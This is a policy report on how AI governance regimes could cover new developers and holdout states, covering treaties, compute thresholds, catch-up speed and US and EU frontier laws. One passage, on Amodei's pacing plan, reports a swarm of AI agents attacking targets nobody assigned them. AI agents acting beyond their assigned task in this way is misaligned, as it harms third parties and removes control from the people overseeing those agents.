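# Bringing new companies and outsider states under AI governance regimes

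## AI governance regimes and the actors outside them

An AI governance regime is a set of rules, commitments and bodies that a group of states or companies accepts for the development or use of artificial intelligence. Its first members are the states or companies that were important when it was negotiated, and in AI that group changes quickly. Suppose that at the end of 2026 the developers of the strongest models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed with their governments to admit outside inspectors and to hold back any model that failed a common safety test. A year later, a start-up founded after the deal and a laboratory funded by a government that had no part in the talks each train a model as strong as theirs. Neither has agreed to the inspections or the test. If either one releases its model untested, the members will have accepted these restrictions without making the public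 much safer, and each will have a new reason to stop being cautious.

The start-up and the government in this example are both entrants, meaning companies or states that gain relevant AI capability after others have agreed on the rules. An entrant may be willing to join but never have been invited. A holdout is a state or company that has the capability, or the prospect of it, and declines to join. States join an existing treaty through a formal act called accession. Companies cannot accede to treaties, so a treaty applies to them only through a state's law. Without such a law, they have to sign a pledge of their own.

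A harsher term, "rogue state", turns up often in this debate. American officials used it in the 1990s for governments such as those of Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which they accused of seeking weapons of mass destruction and sponsoring terrorism. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, but the next administration revived it. No treaty defines the term. Critics object that it lumps together governments with little in common and that the states that use it exempt their friends. India, Israel and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons outside the main treaty, but Washington did not call them rogue states. The term is also hard to apply to AI, because a state can hardly defy widely held norms on advanced AI before such norms exist. "Holdout" is usually the better word because it describes only what a state has done.

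Several of the laws below also depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

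### The rules in force in December 2026

Company pledges apply most directly to frontier AI developers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since encouraged further voluntary steps. These pledges cover only the companies that make them.

California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar act. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein reports in *When the framework doesn't fit* that a provisional deal of May 2026 postpones the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and that only 8 of the 27 member states had named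 a single point of contact. US export controls restrict which AI chips China can buy.

The only binding international text on AI is a Council of Europe convention that has not yet taken effect. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. It enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, as LexBlog explains. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, and one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from states that are.

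Signing does have some legal effect, because the general law of treaties requires a signatory to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, makes this point in explaining the delay. It also cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but works, for now, as a signal. Governments get credit for signing while putting off the domestic work.

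The convention would not do much about frontier developers even if it were in force. Wade Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, attributes this to a trade-off between strict terms and wide membership. The European Commission and many EU governments preferred a loose text that many states would sign to a strict one that few would, and the United States pressed for rules that covered only public bodies' use of AI. The convention therefore exempts national security and most private-sector activity, leaving each state wide discretion over how to deal with companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply its principles to private actors, but it might have no effect on a new company in a country without such a declaration. China took no part in the negotiations.

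No binding treaty limits AI development. None caps training compute, requires testing before release, or obliges a state to let inspectors into a data centre.

### A regime designed to widen

Some of the demand for something stronger comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies issued a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement reasons, much as in the opening example, that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not yet exist.

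Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with each step including more members than the last. He argued that the plan was urgent because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had assigned them. By pacing, he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm they have done so, not that training should halt.

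The first step applies to individual companies. Each frontier developer embeds a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, and gives them ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for rivals and called on governments to require it of other developers.

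Under the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination needs government support because it is legally difficult for competitors. The third step extends coordination to authoritarian governments as far as possible, with attention to how to verify compliance. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei was more specific about what states might agree on: a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

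The plan sensibly puts verification first. A company that has admitted evaluators has something to show a sceptical rival or a foreign government before asking either to make the same promise. The plan is weaker on why the last group would join. The September essay presents pacing as compatible with the United States' lead in AI. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Beijing could see this as an invitation to accept limits while staying behind, and the plan would have to offer something else to compensate. A start-up might have a similar complaint about standards that today's leaders agree among themselves. Amodei acknowledges that past calls for regulation brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes the rules to suit itself.

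### What the United States and China have agreed

An incident hotline is a modest start on the third step. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, and that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. The White House then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports. China's state news agency confirmed both in *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026).

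The United States and China have an agreement, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert. Christopher LaRoche, whom the article cites, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Before the summit, the analyst Paul Triolo had expected the two governments to try to settle basic terms such as what a frontier model is, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Their public statements use different names for the technology, which the White House calls "super intelligence" and Beijing calls AI.

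A second understanding followed in November, when the two leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding.

None of this would let a third country join if it built a frontier model next year. The hotline connects two governments, and nothing published about it provides for more members or imposes a duty on any company.

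Broader proposals have the opposite problem. They have many supporters, but these do not include the United States and China, the two states that matter most. On 21 September, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, called for safety tests before deployment and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign and that the call is not binding. Two days later, at the Security Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against an "us-vs-them clique" that forces other countries to take sides, according to Business Standard's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026),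 but he also called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. China's stated concern is therefore a group run by other countries, while the United States objects to any global regulator.

### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the regime with the longest record of dealing with outsiders. The five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and in exchange gains access to civilian nuclear technology. To let others check that promise, each of these members signs an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and makes an initial declaration of all its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the declaration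 with plant records, take measurements, and install seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. This system of accounting and inspection is called safeguards. An optional Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997 after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors, extends their access to places a state has not declared. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. A member may withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

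### Four kinds of outsider

The treaty's record suggests that "outsider" covers very different cases. For AI, it helps to separate four kinds of outsider, because a measure that works on one can be useless on another.

A new company in a member state is the easiest actor to bring under a regime by law. The state has authority over the company's founders, premises and bank accounts, so a statute covering every developer above a certain threshold applies whether or not the company agrees. The regime can still fail if nobody notices the company in time, or if it consists of voluntary pledges, which the company is free to ignore.

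Members of a regime lack the authority over a company in a non-member state that they have over their own companies, but they can set conditions on its access to their customers, chips, rented computing power or investment. The EU's AI Act sets conditions on access to the European market, so it gives the EU little leverage over a developer with no customers or assets there. The alternative is to persuade the company's home government to intervene.

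Some states want to join and cannot. A state outside the Council of Europe needs the unanimous approval of existing parties to join its AI convention, so a single objector can keep it out. India faced a similar obstacle when it applied in 2016 to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states that decides by consensus, and China resisted. Other governments lack a seat or the staff to use one. Deasey-Weinstein works on AI policy for the Cayman Islands, which has 89,000 people and no dedicated AI regulator. She cites a UN count of 118 countries that took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Threats would achieve nothing with these countries, which need an admission procedure with published conditions and often money and technical help to meet them.

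The hardest case is a state that refuses to join, or joins and later leaves. Members can try to make membership more valuable, penalize staying out, or restrict the inputs the state needs, but each can push it towards a rival group. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). A government can therefore stay out of a Western-led regime while being a founding member of a Chinese-led one, and may not see itself as an outsider.

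Companies can also move between these groups. A start-up that dislikes a member state's rules can re-register in a non-member state and bring its staff and model weights (the files that contain the trained model). The members then face a foreign company that they could have regulated at home before it moved.

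## How fast new actors reach regulated capabilities

How long a regime has to deal with these outsiders depends on how soon they can match a capability its members have agreed to control. A well-funded developer that trains its own model probably reaches that capability about a year after the leaders. An actor that can copy someone else's model needs much less time.

### Two effects of better algorithms

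Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of this. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys a better model over time. In the paper's example, a large investor is the first to train a model with "Capability X". Later efficiency gains let a second actor with a moderate budget do the same, but by then the large investor has a much stronger model.

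The delay before followers catch up gives a regime some warning. If its members include the leaders, they will usually encounter a new danger first and can use the time to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws that a new model can exploit. But an entrant with the equivalent of last year's best model can still do whatever damage that model could do. A rule that applies only to the few strongest models at any moment would therefore miss entrants just as they reached the capability that had worried the members.

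*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that each year the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10, while the price of running the leading models rises by a factor of 3 to 18.

### The fall in training compute

The most useful measurement for this purpose comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A single benchmark, or standard test, is often too hard for weak models and too easy for strong ones, so the paper merges the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score. It then assumes that, among models built with the same methods and data, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

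C = k log F + b

Here C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is how much extra compute raises the score, and b is the quality of the algorithms. k averages 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the strongest models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

Suppose that a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and that this requirement falls sixfold each year. It would drop to 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over 15 months. A law with a threshold of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP would stop covering new models with this capability almost at once. A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would cover them until the 15 months had passed.

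The sixfold figure is a central estimate from a very wide range, mainly because each Llama family contains only four models and the families disagree about k. Different choices within the same paper give quite different deadlines:

| Basis of the estimate | Fall in compute per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 only | 4-fold | 20 months |
| First Llama family only | 5-fold | 17 months |
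| All three families | 6-fold | 15 months |
| All three, counting only the best algorithms at each date | 9-fold | 13 months |
| Llama 3.1 only | 20-fold | 9 months |

The paper questions the Llama 3.1 result, and its full range is from no fall to a 50-fold fall. A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for an even higher rate among developers who are catching up, though a commenter considers it an overestimate. Fifteen months is a reasonable guess for planning, but a regime should have some measures ready in nine months.

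### Whether smaller developers gain as much

The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that changes in how performance scales with model size and data made a negligible contribution to progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reached a different conclusion through experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

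Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements one at a time from a small transformer (the design behind today's language models) and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. The improvements they tested this way reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten in total. The transformer itself needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design, to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When they extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the transformer and a later change in how developers balance model size against data made up 88% of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones.

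*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this result and gives an extreme version of it, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. While T is larger than A, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become, so the entrant needs more chips to advance. The paper also offers another possible explanation for the pattern, that developers invented algorithms suited to large scale because their supply of compute was growing. If so, a start-up or state that is short of chips might find different algorithms if it looked for them.

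None of this affects the 15-month example much, because the entrant has a tenth of the leader's compute, and a method that works at 10²⁶ FLOP probably works nearly as well at 10²⁵. The differences build up over much larger gaps. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. Long extrapolations are therefore less reliable. Four years of sixfold annual gains would reduce the compute needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP capability to below 10²³ FLOP, which many university laboratories could afford, but the transformer experiments are a good reason to doubt that this will happen. Those experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, though, so they too provide little direct evidence about the frontier.

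### What Anthropic disclosed

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, but on 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with considerably less. He wrote that the models below 10²⁶ FLOP included some that advanced the frontier. The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own could miss capable models and that the company had been recommending 10²⁵ since June, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

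The news alarmed some supporters of international limits on AI. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) pointed out that many proposed agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and that clusters too small to attract monitoring may soon be enough for dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied by quoting McCandlish, whose statement covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the worst dangers appear only in models of that size, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP still has some use for now. Nesov guesses that a developer with this year's better methods would need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match the first Fable model, which Anthropic released in June.

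Training compute has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models had nearly identical pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan uses the figures to show how much developers can gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for completing tasks. An entrant that starts from someone else's base model can go straight to that stage.

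### How many models to expect

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts, with 90% confidence, 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10²⁶. It estimates how much compute the world will have for AI and what share will go to training, then divides that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The median forecast is probably too low, according to the paper, because its database covers only notable models.

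The error could be in the opposite direction for the higher threshold. Developers that can set records with less than 10²⁶ FLOP have less reason to keep making their training runs bigger. In 2025, OpenAI had already used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. One reason, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, was a shortage of chips, since a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them.

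Nobody has a reliable current count of developers with models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates put more than 30 models above that threshold by mid-2025, but they rest partly on guesses about undisclosed training compute, and McCandlish says outsiders have generally guessed too high for Claude. Regulators would need mandatory reporting to know how many developers they were dealing with.

### The lag between leaders and followers

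The best developers are less than 15 months apart. In late 2025, the ten strongest models were within about 0.2 points of each other on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the frontier was advancing by 0.55 points a year. At that rate, the tenth model was less than five months behind the first.

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, now come from Chinese companies and trail the American leaders by some months. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less on several measures. The practical lag could be longer, because small models tend to be less dependable on long tasks and benchmark scores may overstate their abilities.

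The gap between leading developers and followers could also grow. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If followers cannot match this pace, they will fall further behind the best model. That should reassure regulators only to a limited extent, since followers may still reach any particular dangerous capability as soon as before.

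### Shortcuts

An entrant can skip most of the research and training behind a frontier model, most easily by downloading open weights and training them further for its own purposes. Once thousands of people have copies of the weights, no agreement among governments can withdraw them.

A new developer can also use distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. The sixfold estimate leaves out distilled models because their training compute does not reflect the work that went into the stronger model. The 15-month figure is therefore likely too long for an entrant that distils.

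A new actor can save even more by stealing a model. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. The owner might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing that model. The thief would get only that version, though, and not necessarily the knowledge to build the next one.

People take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI leaders founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and each raised at least a billion dollars before releasing a product. Anthropic tries to protect this know-how. McCandlish said the company removed details from METR's report partly because they could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

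An entrant also does not need to build its own data centre, which can take years, if a cloud company will rent it chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip since 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Ten thousand of them would complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about a month. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, this would cost around $20 million. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost around $200 million, which many governments and a fair number of start-ups could still afford.

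### What remains scarce

The final training run is a small part of a leading developer's costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of this pays for serving customers, but leading developers also need a lot of compute to test research ideas.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By this formula, an entrant with researchers as good as Anthropic's and a tenth of its research compute would progress about 35% as fast. The exponents are rough, but they may explain why an entrant might catch up with a published method fairly quickly and then struggle to overtake anyone.

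Chips are the tightest limit for China. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the estimated computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, and some buy smuggled ones, so they have more computing capacity than this one site provides. Electricity matters less for a single training run than for a large AI industry. The 10,000 chips in the example above would draw roughly 14 megawatts, but an entrant that wanted to run millions of copies of its model would need far more chips and power.

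The cost of running a model is also falling quickly, which loosens this last limit. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 13-fold a year on average, with the rate slowing from 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new to 4.7-fold two years later. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. These are prices for using models, so they do not show how soon a new actor could train one, and competition between sellers may explain part of the early fall. They do mean that an actor with a copied model and a small stock of chips can get more work out of them each year.

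### Who is close to the frontier now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and a US-led regime could regulate all three because they are American companies. Among developers outside such a regime, the Chinese are closest to matching them. They already have capable models, skilled researchers and a large home market, and their main shortage is chips. New companies founded by senior staff from the leading laboratories could also come close within a year or two if investors paid for enough compute.

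The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy but depend on foreign chips, and neither has produced a model that competes with the best. Russian companies train their own language models, but sanctions restrict their access to advanced hardware, and their models are also well behind the best.

North Korea is much further away. It has no publicly known model near the frontier, cannot legally buy advanced chips from the main suppliers, and has chronic electricity shortages. It is most likely to get a powerful model by downloading or stealing one, and its state hackers have shown considerable skill at theft. With few chips, it could run only a few copies, but those may be enough to help plan a cyberattack. A limit on training compute would not prevent this.

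## Laws that cover a new company automatically

A new company could reach the frontier within a year or two, which leaves little time to negotiate with it. A law can apply without negotiation to any company that meets a stated test. Value-added tax works this way, since a business has to register once its sales pass a set figure. A frontier AI law of this kind needs a test, a deadline for notifying the regulator, a first set of duties, and penalties for companies that ignore them.

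The EU and California already have laws that cover new companies automatically, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU law's requirements depend mainly on the model, while those of the American laws also depend on the company's revenue. The American laws therefore require much less of a newcomer with a powerful model but few customers.

### The European Union

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models ("high-impact capabilities") or if the European Commission designates it. The law presumes systemic risk once a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission guidelines, 2025).

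The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the test, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A developer books its chips and plans its run well in advance, so it usually knows before training starts that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the second condition, the Commission should therefore learn of a new developer while its model is still unfinished.

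The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. This could become a loophole for companies that trail the leading developers. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, so a company that matches last year's best model could argue that its own is now ordinary, even if it has the capabilities that worried regulators a year ago. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

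If a provider doesn't report a model, the Commission may still designate it and add it to the list after learning about it by other means. The Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It bases that decision on criteria such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of business users. To request a reassessment, the provider must wait at least six months after designation and give new reasons.

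All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models carry systemic risk must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Most of the relevant companies comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative gives regulators someone to contact within their jurisdiction, although the developer's money and computers may be elsewhere.

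The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to the model, and it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fixed amount matters for newcomers because 3% of a very small turnover would be a very small fine. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. This power is a serious threat to a company that sells access through its own servers, but it would achieve much less against one that has already published its model's weights.

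### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers two tiers of developers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the total. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

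A developer in the lower tier has light duties. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report with details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger. The definition of an incident is narrow, so a theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury.

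Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They have to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's two-week notice, so a developer can cross 10²⁶ FLOP without telling the state government. State officials might first learn of the model from the company's website on the day of release. The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that fails to publish its release report breaks the law, but the attorney general can't seek a fine under the act.

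New York and Illinois copied both tiers and added a form of registration. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. Other breaches by large developers can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. All frontier developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

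Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It goes further than New York's by requiring a yearly independent audit. New York legislators dropped a requirement for outside auditors from their bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. This is a sensible way to treat a newcomer, because the company knows its deadline from the start and has time to hire an auditor, and the state does not have to negotiate a timetable with it.

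Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, including foreign companies. However, states could have difficulty collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets.

### Proposals for a federal law

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft (FGS Global, *AI Policy Newsletter*, 2026). Sponsors circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. Under *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), licensed private organisations would audit frontier developers.

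An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has a much simpler trigger. It would require any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, whatever the developer's revenue, and would fine developers that refuse at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

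*Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal Anthropic published in June 2026, would cover a developer whose models require more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to publish a risk report every six months and engage an independent evaluator. The proposal also sets out ways for a government agency to block dangerous models.

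The size test fits badly with the argument for the proposal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before sale, and describes the testing duty as applying to models above a compute threshold, without mentioning revenue. A regulator would be unlikely to let a new manufacturer sell an untested airliner because it had few customers. But the size test does make it difficult to accuse Anthropic of using the proposal to try to shut out small competitors, since the burden would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

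A federal law could also reduce existing coverage. President Trump has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and Anthropic has asked Congress not to do so unless it also passes a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). If Congress replaced the state laws with one that applied only to today's largest companies, newcomers would lose even the light duties they have now.

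### One start-up under each test

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It had $40 million in revenue last year and spends $800 million a year on research. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, the run would cost a little over $400 million and take 50,000 chips almost four months.

| Law or proposal | Test | Duties of the start-up | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Full | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
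| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Light | Publish a short report at release |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Light | Publish a short report at release |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same as California | Light | Publish a short report at release |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Full | Join the federal testing programme |
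| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, and over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | None | None |

The start-up has full duties in the EU only if it puts the model on the European market. If it does so and ignores those duties, it can be fined up to €15 million, more than a third of its annual revenue. The three American states could not fine it for neglecting its release report or failing to report an incident.

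The revenue test also takes effect late, because the laws count revenue from the preceding calendar year. Suppose the start-up begins training on 1 February 2027, releases the model in June, and has revenue of $600 million for the year. It becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028, after selling a frontier model for about seven months without having to publish a safety framework. Its Illinois audit duty starts at the end of March. The leading developers are only months apart, so by the time the heavier duties apply, several competitors may have models as strong as the one that should have triggered them.

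A company that uses its model only internally, for example to speed up its own research, could avoid the heavier duties for much longer. It would have no release to report and perhaps no revenue. Large developers must tell the states about risks from internal use, but smaller ones must report only incidents. Investors have already funded companies without a product, such as Safe Superintelligence.

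Better algorithms create another gap. If the start-up could build an equally capable model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would no longer be covered by any of the three state laws or the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but it would still be well above the European threshold. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs makes this quite likely. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, as estimated earlier, it would take only about five months.

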